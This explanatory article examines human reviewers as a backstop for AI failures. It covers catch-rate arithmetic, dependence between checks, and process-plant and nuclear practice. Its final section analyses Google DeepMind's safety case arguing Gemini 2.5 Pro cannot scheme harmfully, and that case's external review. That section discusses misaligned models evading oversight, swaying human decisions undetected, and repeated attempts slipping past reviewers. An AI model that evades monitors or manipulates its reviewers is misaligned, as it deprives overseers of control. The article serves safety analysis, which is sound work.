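# Reliability targets that count on a human reviewer to catch AI failures

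## What a reliability target asks of a human reviewer

A reliability target limits how often a system may fail in use, for instance to one failure in 10,000 actions. Many AI systems cannot meet such a target alone, so the organisation that deploys them adds a *human backstop*, a person it expects to catch the system's failures before they cause harm. For example, a developer might approve each command before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) runs it, or a radiologist might check an automated reading of a scan. The target then applies to the system and the person together, and whether they meet it depends on how often the person catches the system's failures.

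That number belongs in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and they revise them from the first design until the system goes out of service. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI, taking a whole-system approach. A safety case usually relies on several safeguards, and the reduction in risk that it attributes to one of them is that safeguard's *credit*. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the term in its guidance on changes to operator actions "that are credited for safety", as when a plant replaces an automatic safety action with a manual one.

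How much credit a reviewer deserves depends on the *catch rate*, which is the share of real failures reaching the reviewer that the reviewer stops. The *miss rate* is one minus the catch rate. A reviewer who notices a fault but has no means of halting the action has not caught it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes successful error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability to spot them, and whether the available interventions work.

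### The arithmetic

What is left after the human check is the *residual failure rate*:

residual failure rate = system failure rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

If a system fails once in 100 actions and the target is one failure in 10,000, a person who reviews every action must catch 99% of the failures, since 0.01 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0001. A reviewer who catches 90% leaves one failure in 1,000 actions, ten times the target. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a catch rate of 13.6% for testers approving a coding agent's commands. At that rate, one failure remains in about 116 actions, which is little better than the one in 100 without review.

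The next table gives the same system's residual failure rate depending on whether the reviewer sees every action or only a random sample.

| Catch rate | Every action reviewed | 90% reviewed | Half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 917 | 1 in 198 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 526 | 1 in 182 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 116 | 1 in 114 | 1 in 107 |

Skipping a tenth of the actions ruins even the excellent reviewer's result, because the skipped actions go on failing at the full rate of one in 100. Turned around, the formula gives the catch rate that a target requires:

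required catch rate = (1 − target ÷ system failure rate) ÷ share reviewed

In this example, the required catch rate exceeds 100% if the person reviews less than 99% of the actions, so no reviewer could meet the target. A small drop in the catch rate also matters far more when the rate is high. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles the number of failures that get through, while a drop from 14% to 13% increases it by about 1%.

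Deployers often choose which actions to review by some sign of risk rather than at random. The formula should then use the share of *failures* that reach the reviewer. That share can be much larger than the share of actions reviewed if the sign predicts failures well, or smaller if it misses the failures that matter.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show what this accounting looks like with the reviewer's term in the open. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a method from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for a given job, count successes where the formula above counts failures:

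reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

Chatrath and colleagues use clinical audit as their test case. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. If that confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. No clinician reviewed these cases in the study, so the researchers assumed that review resolves 90% of them correctly. The agents' success rate on cases accepted without review stayed below 90% at every threshold. With the assumed reviewer, therefore, no review policy could lift the combined system above 90%, and a 95% target would have been out of reach.

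Two agents in the study had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the other for 29.6%. If clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they review, they contribute about 35 and 27 percentage points of the combined reliability, but that contribution is entirely assumed. If they resolved 80%, reliability would fall by about four and three points, respectively.

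The success rate of review in that formula includes cases the agent had already answered correctly, so it can differ from the share of wrong answers the clinician catches and corrects. Suppose the agent had answered 60% of the cases sent to the clinician correctly, and the clinician left those answers alone. The clinician would then need to catch and correct only 75% of the wrong answers to reach a 90% success rate. Anyone who reuses a "90% reviewer" figure in another calculation needs to know which of the two rates it refers to.

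The other paper, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), simulates a system that flags probable payment errors in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, for a person to correct. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, then varies that rate. With review of AI flags only, 17 jurisdictions reach the error target at a 60% correction rate and 21 at 100%. With ordinary review added, the counts are 24 and 27. Varying the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100%, with the correction rate held at 80%, also gives 17 and 21 for AI flags alone. The two rates affected the outcome equally, as expected, because they are multiplied together.

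### When two checks multiply

Multiplication comes with a condition. The chance that a fault gets past two checks is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by the first does not make a miss by the second more likely.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) multiplies human and AI miss rates to argue that an imperfect AI assistant can still make a laboratory safer. A researcher who overlooks 20% of hazards and an assistant that overlooks 30% would together overlook 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and overlooks half, they would together overlook 15%. Both figures are projections. With the same 20% and 30%, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if the two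 never overlook the same hazard, to 20%, if the assistant overlooks everything the researcher does. Radpour expects human and AI errors to stay largely uncorrelated while the AI acts as an adviser or auditor, since a language model does not get tired, but says the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. That exception is rather large for a human backstop, whose whole job is to judge what the AI system has already produced.

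The tendency of two checks to miss the same failures is *dependence*. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software that AI models write, defend and test, expresses it as an extra term. Let *b* be the probability that the builder of the software makes a flaw on a given task, and *t* the probability that the tester misses that flaw. If the two work separately on each task, then over all tasks

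P(flaw escapes) = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the tester. Ghanem, following Eckhardt and Lee's earlier reliability model, considers this the usual case because some inputs are hard for everyone. An experiment by Knight and Leveson supports this for people. Programmers independently wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

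Suppose one task in five is hard. The system fails on 4% of the hard tasks and 0.25% of the others, or 1% overall, and the reviewer misses flaws at the same rates. Multiplying the two overall rates gives one escaped failure in 10,000 tasks. The true rate is about one in 3,100, because most of the system's failures occur on the hard tasks, where the reviewer is also most likely to miss them.

Ghanem proposes to measure the effect with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own flaws divided by the miss rate on flaws planted independently of the system. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example, the reviewer catches 99% of planted flaws spread evenly over the tasks but 96.75% of the system's own failures, a ratio of 3.25. The residual-rate formula is exact only if it uses the catch rate for the system's own failures. Using a rate from other faults,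 or from the same reviewer's work on another system, assumes independence again. Ghanem also points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and most human backstops work this way.

### Approval rates

Review software can record the *approval rate*, the share of all items, good and bad, that a reviewer lets through, without extra effort. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. That figure alone can't show whether users review the prompts very well or not at all.

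Picture 1,000 items, of which the reviewer rejects 30. If 30 items are bad and the reviewer rejects exactly those, the catch rate is 100%. If 200 are bad, the same 30 rejections catch at most 15% of them and let 170 failures through. If 30 are bad and the reviewer happens to reject 30 sound ones, the catch rate is zero. In general,

approval rate = 1 − (share bad × catch rate) − (share good × false-alarm rate)

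where the false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the reviewer rejects. That is one equation with three unknowns. For the system that fails once in 100 actions, a 97% approval rate fits every catch rate from 0% to 100%. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and still takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It may well be right, but the support for that has to come from a test in which somebody knows which items are bad.

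A catch rate reported without a false-alarm rate can make a reviewer look better than they are. Someone who rejects everything catches every failure but also rejects all the sound work. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to AI models that check recommendations, therefore separates *sensitivity*, how well an overseer tells flawed work from sound work, from the *criterion*, how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has lost its automated checker. In that model, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill. But the reviewer also rejects much more good work, which a busy deployer may not tolerate for long.

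### What makes the assumption silent

An assumption about a reviewer is *silent* when the deployer states a target for the whole system but does not state, measure or monitor the reviewer catch rate required to meet that target.

Stating the assumed catch rate is the easy part. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, a catch rate of 100%. That is generous, but the paper states the assumption openly and gives a reason for it (reviewer error would have obscured the structure under study), and a reader can substitute a lower figure. Chatrath and colleagues, who assume 90%, go further. They attach the assumption to the result, so that an agent qualifies at a target only "under the declared review assumption", and they report a break-even value, the lowest rate of review success at which the agent would still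 qualify. A deployer can compare that value with the performance of actual reviewers. Where the outcomes of real reviews exist, the method uses them instead of the assumption and requires the lower confidence bound on reliability, not just the estimate, to meet the target.

More often, there seems to be nothing to test. Gaube and colleagues find that proposals for human oversight typically do not specify what the oversight should consist of, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar criticism of one developer's safety case. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Gan and Gan remark that including reviewers in a process diagram does not show whether they can recognise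 the relevant errors.

The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For certain biometric systems, two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement. Separate verification is a sensible guard against dependence between reviewers, but the article sets no detection rate for one person or for two. A deployer could therefore comply with its wording and still not know how many failures the reviewers catch.

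Monitoring matters because a catch rate can change after it is measured. In another illustration from Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. But it stops paying for its staff to practise, and they detect 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the staff keep in practice and detect 75%. These figures come from a model, not from observations, but they show how a catch rate measured while the checker works could mislead.

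Three well-documented tendencies make a human reviewer more likely to miss AI failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as a monitoring task goes on. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on it back to laboratory studies of 1948. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in visual search.

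Rare failures are a particular problem for the residual-rate formula because its two terms, the AI's failure rate and the share of failures the reviewer misses, look separate but can be linked. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%, and failures may well be as rare for someone reviewing an AI system good enough to deploy. If developers cut such a system's failure rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the reviewer sees a failure a tenth as often, and the formula predicts a tenfold gain only if the reviewer still catches the same share.

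## How process and nuclear plants put a number on a human check

Fuel depots, chemical works and nuclear plants also rely on people to catch failures, and for decades their engineers have written down how often they expect those people to succeed. The figures are rough, and some are based on surprisingly little evidence. But a site that counts on an operator has to state how much it expects that person to reduce risk, and it has to show that the job meets certain conditions before claiming any reduction.

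### Layer of protection analysis

Process plants commonly use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), which treats each safeguard as a layer with its own chance of failing. The Process Safety Leadership Group explained in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) how to apply LOPA to petrol tanks that might overflow. The group brought UK regulators and industry together after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot.

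Analysts start from the hazardous event and work back to its causes, called initiating events. They estimate how often each cause occurs each year. For a human error, they multiply the number of times people do the task in a year by the chance of error each time. In the group's example, a weekly task with a 1% chance of error gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year.

Next, the analysts list the layers that could stop the error from becoming an overflow. They assign each one a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. For a layer that depends on a person, this includes the miss rate from the previous section, plus any failures of the equipment the person uses. Then they multiply:

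overflows per year = initiating events per year × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

By convention, analysts consider an automatic shutdown last, so it has to supply whatever risk reduction is still missing. Suppose a site tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years from this error, and the only other layer is an operator who responds to a high-level alarm. If the operator fails one time in ten, 0.052 errors a year get past them, and the shutdown may fail at most once in 520 demands. If the analyst assumes that the operator fails only one time in 100 when the true rate is one in ten, they will accept a shutdown that fails once in 52 demands, which is ten times more often than the site can tolerate.

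A safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, decides what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. A level alarm alone doesn't qualify, because it only detects. In the simplest form of the analysis, an independent layer shares no components, including people, with the initiating event or another layer. If an operator's mistake starts the event, the cautious assumption is that the same operator will also respond wrongly to the alarm.

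Auditability means the site keeps checking that the layer still works. For people, the group suggests emergency exercises and observed practical tests. It also wants some equivalent of the functional tests engineers run on hardware.

### The limit on an operator's credit

The lowest failure probability usually allowed for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1, which is a tenfold reduction in risk. The Leadership Group takes this limit from IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented safety systems in process plants, and specifies "no less than 0.1" for an ordinary alarm. The limit covers the whole chain, from the sensor through the operator to the valve or pump that ends the danger, so it applies even if one link is more reliable. If the operators may be under time pressure, the analyst may need to use a higher failure probability.

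HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, also gives 0.1 as the typical figure for a well-designed system. The lowest figure it accepts is 0.01, and only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and keeps them under review. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors, requires a site that claims to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten to treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment together as a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 is the recognised good practice for such systems. The Leadership Group would then expect a specialist to assess the chance of human error at each step: observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out.

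For a person reviewing an AI's work, a failure probability of 0.1 means catching 90% of the AI's failures, and 0.01 means catching 99%. The reviewer in the previous section who had to catch 99% of an agent's failures would therefore have to match HSE's best case for a carefully managed control room.

Even a claim of 0.1 depends on conditions. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, an operator must always be available, and the alarm must have high priority and clearly indicate the hazard. Written instructions must give the correct response, and operators must have practised it. They must also have time to complete all four steps between the alarm and the point of no return. The group says analysts should estimate the time needed by a new operator, or by an experienced one who has never seen this particular alarm, rather than by someone who finds the answer obvious. Failures are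 rare on a well-run site, so nearly all its operators may fit that description, and drills matter most there.

HSE also summarises advice on alarms with a safety role from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA says the operator's response should be "simple, obvious and invariant", and the site should state and verify the workload and performance it claims for the operator.

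### Too many alarms

An operator who responds well to one alarm can miss most of them when there are a hundred. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the numerical limits from EEMUA's guide (publication 191), the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. In steady operation, the target is about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before taking on the next alarm.

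An *alarm flood* begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood. For the busiest 10 minutes, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 set a target of at most 10 alarms, while EEMUA's figure is 20.

The alarm rate at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, far exceeded all of these limits before the plant exploded in July 1994. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that a lightning strike upset the plant, and for several hours alarms arrived at an estimated rate of more than one every two to three seconds. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Split equally, that is 125 per operator every ten minutes, more than 12 times the flood threshold. HSE's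 *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings and says it made the operators' response less effective.

A flood of alarms undermines the case for crediting the operator because the 0.1 figure depends on the operator being able to pick out the alarm and having time for the steps that follow. Floods also tend to come during upsets. The IChemE Safety Centre remarks that operators don't really need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. A failure probability measured during stable operation would therefore be a poor guide to how often operators fail during an upset.

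An average alarm rate can hide long stretches at unacceptable rates. VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* shows this at a plant that averages 16.5 alarms an hour. That is above the usual maximum of 12 but below the site's own threshold for action, so the average might not worry anyone. Similarly, the average workload of a person reviewing AI output could look reasonable even though cases arrive in bursts.

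### One person checking another

An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but a second person who checks finished work gets no such signal. Most human backstops are closer to this second job. The Leadership Group is more sceptical about it, and says checks often reduce risk less than people expect. Operators may be reluctant to check each other, or may assume that an experienced colleague got it right. The group asks analysts to explain why a checker would spot an error that the person who made it missed.

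It works through the question for someone who has to open a valve by hand:

- If the operator forgets to open the valve, the check may never happen, because finishing the task is what prompts it.
- If the operator opens the wrong valve and tells the checker which one to look at, the checker will confirm that the wrong valve is open.
- If the operator opens the right valve only partway, the checker needs to see something that the operator could not.

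Adding a checker can also raise the rate of errors that reach the check, because people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. The group's rule is that an analyst who is in doubt, or can't justify a benefit from the check, should claim none.

The group grades a checker's dependence on the first person as low, moderate, high or complete, with no level for zero dependence. The group leaves the error probabilities to specialists in *human reliability analysis*. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), describes three phases of this work: identifying possible errors, building them into a model of the overall risk, and estimating their probabilities.

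The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is one of the most widely used methods. Swain and Guttmann developed it for the nuclear industry in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). THERP gives a formula for the chance that a second task fails once the first has failed. The analyst chooses a level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. When the second task is checking the first, *k* in the formula is the miss rate the checker would have if the two people were independent.

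| Dependence | Miss rate after the first person's error | If *k* = 0.1 | If *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.151 |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and certain failure, with certain failure weighted 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Suppose the first person errs on one task in ten and the checker, working independently, would miss one error in ten. An error would then get through on 1% of tasks if the check were independent, and on 5.5% if dependence were high.

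The weights also set a minimum miss rate. Even a careful checker misses at least 5% of the errors under low dependence, and at least half under high dependence. According to THERP, no reviewer with even low dependence on an AI system could catch 99% of its failures. Better training would lower *k* but not the minimum miss rate. To lower that minimum, the deployer would have to make the check more independent, for instance by giving the reviewer a separate source of information.

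### What the figures rest on

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis in their handbook for the 5%, 14% and 50% figures and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

The alarm limits have a similar history. VanCamp, who sat on the ISA-18.2 committee and worked for a company that sells alarm systems, says the limits came largely from the practical experience of the firms on the committees, and that more research on operators is needed to validate them.

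Some analysts set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors, even when multiplying the individual probabilities gives a lower number. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) suggest that the original advice may have been only a prompt to look again for hidden dependence between the errors, but people have often read it as an absolute limit.

Yang and Park tried to replace judgement with data from student operators who ran a simulated reactor startup. For each pair of actions, they counted how often the second action failed in runs where the first had failed. In one pair, the first action failed in five of 15 runs, and the second also failed in one of those five. That gives a weight of about 20%, assuming the second action would otherwise fail one time in 1,000. Across the eight pairs they list, the weights range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

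The sample probably isn't representative, so this result is less alarming than it would otherwise be. Each pair had only 12 to 16 runs and one or two joint failures. The list includes no pairs that never failed together, which would have scored zero. The students were also carrying out successive actions themselves, not checking someone else's. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator, which shows how hard it is to collect data on rare failures.

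The NRC has since drawn on behavioural and cognitive science to develop a dependence model of how a first failure changes the situation the next person faces. It also funded a review of the technical basis for how one of its newer methods adjusts error probabilities to working conditions.

So an AI developer shouldn't use 0.1 as if someone had measured it for their reviewers. The figure is more useful as a cap on claimed reliability, because anyone who claims more has to justify it. It could still be too generous for a particular operator at a given site, but an inspector can see the claim and ask for the evidence.

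### How reviewing an AI system compares

A person who approves an AI agent's commands meets some of the conditions for an alarm response more easily than most control-room operators do. If the agent waits for an answer, the person cannot respond too late to stop the command, and refusing it is a simple action that takes effect at once.

The 0.1 figure is for people who respond to a problem that an instrument has already found, but the approver has to find the problem first. An alarm sounds because a sensor has measured something abnormal, while an agent may ask for permission whether or not anything is wrong. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats relying on operators to notice an overflow as a separate case, requiring formal checks at set intervals and giving no credit for occasional ones. A monitor that flagged suspicious commands could serve as the alarm. But if it ran on the same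 model as the agent, it would not count as a separate layer in a simple LOPA, because the two would share a component.

Independence is also often weak because the developer who approves a command may have written the instruction behind it. If that instruction was wrong, the developer caused the initiating event, and a cautious analyst would give their check no credit. If the agent made the mistake, the developer may still be judging the command by the agent's own explanation, like a checker whom the operator has told which valve to inspect. A radiologist who studies a scan before seeing the AI's reading is more independent, since the scan is a separate source of information.

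The alarm-rate limits don't apply directly to agent requests, because they allow time for a physical process to recover, and a harmless command may take only seconds to approve. Still, an agent that asks for permission once a minute makes ten requests in ten minutes. If the same person also reviews a second agent, the combined rate would count as an alarm flood in a control room.

Auditability is the condition that AI deployers could most easily meet. They can plant bad commands among real ones and count how many the approver stops, which is much easier than staging an emergency at a fuel depot. An approver nobody has tested, however good, would not qualify as a protection layer under the Leadership Group's rules.

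## Google DeepMind's safety case and its premise about human oversight

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on human oversight in a 2025 safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not state how often it expected that oversight to fail. A fuel depot that relies on an operator has to give such a figure for that person. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues) sets out the case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) examines it.

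The case is about *scheming*, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model with such goals is *misaligned*. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned. They did not try to prove that the model has the right goals, which is a harder problem.

### How oversight sets the bar for stealth

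The argument turns on two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to get around oversight, and *situational awareness* is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model works. The steps are:

1. Oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company or taking it over. The diagram of the safety case puts this more strongly, saying that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".
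2. The company will oversee AI agents at least as closely as it oversees employees.
3. AI agents are similar enough to employees for the comparison to hold.
4. A misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.
5. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
6. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities.
7. So the model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

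Steps 2 and 3 are premises that, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the comparison with employees needs in order to work.

The first three steps determine what the stealth tests mean. If oversight stops everyone except the most skilled people, a model less stealthy than those people is harmless, but if oversight stops only clumsy attempts, a model with the same test scores could still do severe harm. In terms of catch rate, the premise is that the company's reviewers stop practically every seriously harmful act by anyone below the top level of human stealth.

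### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby for building and examining safety cases. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, specific doubts about a claim or step in the argument, and attach each one to the part it challenges.

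Each reviewer first read the case alone. Two of them later checked its logic line by line, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. One is about human oversight.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because they wanted to counter the developer's bias towards confirming its own safety case. Readers can therefore expect a list of objections rather than an estimate of the risk. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

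### Five objections to relying on oversight

The first objection is that Google DeepMind described human oversight too loosely for anyone to measure how often it would catch a failure. Phuong and colleagues did not define who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop it, how quickly those people can step in, or how they escalate a problem. They also did not specify which tasks and tools the model has or how many copies run at once. "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

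Another objection is that Google DeepMind asserted the human baseline without demonstrating it. The diagram gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper. The closest thing they found was a short paragraph about employees, which they call an intuitive analogy.

The reviewers answer it with cases in which ordinary oversight failed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at an estimated $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite says "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more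 than $460 million. In both incidents, someone had access to a system where one change could have very large effects, and ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change. Neither incident required exceptional stealth. The reviewers also name the Société Générale case but give no figures for it.

Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion. Still, one real counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

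Google DeepMind's paragraph was about sabotage, and it is less clear what these accidents show about that. They are relevant because a saboteur could presumably make the same change and pass it off as a mistake. But they can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody has counted the dangerous changes that reviewers at such firms stopped. The two incidents are compatible with reviewers catching 99.99% of dangerous changes.

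The third objection is to comparing AI systems with employees. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, and they may be so skilled in narrow areas, such as coding, that a reviewer can't follow their work. Copies of one model also share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so they may all make the same mistake at once, which a thousand employees would rarely do.

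The reviewers of the safety case also expect oversight in practice to be weaker than the case assumes. *Review capacity*, the number of items reviewers can examine properly in the time they have, is unlikely to grow as fast as AI output. If a team has time to review only a fifth of its agents' changes and picks them at random, even perfect reviewers will stop only about 20% of the failures. A later section covers evidence on this from software teams. Companies also have economic reasons to check less, and people tend to give an agent more freedom as they come to trust it.

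Finally, human reviewers fail in predictable ways. Besides automation bias and time pressure, the counter-case lists alert fatigue (paying less attention to warnings after seeing too many), manipulation by the model's outputs, and mistaken ideas of what an agent can access or do. It cites one of Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. This result casts doubt on the premise of near-perfect oversight, although the test didn't measure how often people catch problems when reviewing code.

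The reviewers add that oversight could weaken over time if AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software later used to oversee them.

These objections show that Google DeepMind had not established its premise, but not how far actual oversight at Google falls short of it, because the reviewers also lacked a catch rate.

### If reviewers catch only some failures

The main claim in the diagram is that the model "could not" cause severe harm. That can't survive a catch rate below 100%, because a model with enough attempts would be likely to get one through. The paper's abstract has the more cautious wording "almost certainly incapable", which might survive. It depends on the number of attempts. If the catch rate is the same for every attempt and the outcomes are independent, then

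chance that at least one harmful act gets through = 1 − (catch rate)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of attempts.

| Catch rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Reviewers would have to catch 99.99% of harmful attempts to keep the chance of severe harm to about 1% over 100 attempts. The highest reliability HSE accepts for a plant operator is equivalent to catching 99%, which would leave a 63% chance of severe harm. An automated monitor that stopped 99% of attempts would lower the catch rate required of reviewers to 99%, but only if the monitor and the reviewers did not tend to miss the same attempts.

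The best reply for Google DeepMind is probably that catching a model once might be enough. A company would normally dismiss an employee it caught sabotaging its systems, and it could likewise withdraw a model. If the attempts came one at a time and the first catch ended them, the chance of harm would equal the miss rate, however many attempts the model had planned. With a 99% catch rate, that chance would be 1%.

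But that works only if reviewers recognise what they have caught. A developer who mistakes a bad change for an ordinary bug and sends it back for correction stops that one failure, but the agent carries on working. Barrett and colleagues say the safety case leaves open whether reviewers have enough context to tell scheming from normal behaviour. Several copies of a model could also act before anyone responds to the first failure caught.

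The catch rate would also depend on the model's stealth, probably declining gradually as stealth improves. Google DeepMind's argument uses a threshold instead, with oversight working below the top human level of stealth and possibly failing above it. The relevant catch rate is the one for a model about as stealthy as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A version of the case that could be checked would therefore need to state:

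- the highest chance of severe harm that Google will accept over a given period;
- how many harmful acts a misaligned model could attempt in that period;
- what share of those acts would reach a reviewer in time to stop them;
- the catch rate for those acts, given the model's level of stealth;
- what the company does after a catch.

The first item on the reviewers' list is the lack of a quantitative target for reducing risk. Without one, nobody can work out the catch rate the company needs. They also ask for evidence of how human reviewers and monitors perform in realistic adversarial conditions, and evidence that the layers of oversight are independent. In effect, they are asking for a catch rate and a measure of how much the layers depend on one another.

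The conclusion could still hold if the premise about oversight fails. A scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness, so showing that it lacks situational awareness would be enough, whatever the human reviewers catch. Barrett and colleagues doubt this argument too. A prompt or tool might supply information that the model would otherwise have to work out for itself, and they judge the tests to be only weak evidence that the model lacks the awareness that matters in deployment.

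### What the authors had already conceded

Phuong and colleagues had already listed several of these problems. They noted that a model might act faster than people can, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, or have a superhuman skill that lets it avoid triggering oversight. They also acknowledged that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code, and that economic incentives might lead a developer to accept weaker oversight.

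Phuong and colleagues still expected the case to hold in the near future, and limited it to immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers criticize them for neither quantifying the risks they had listed nor explaining why those risks were acceptable. The reviewers also call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying AI models, and say its gaps are typical of the field.

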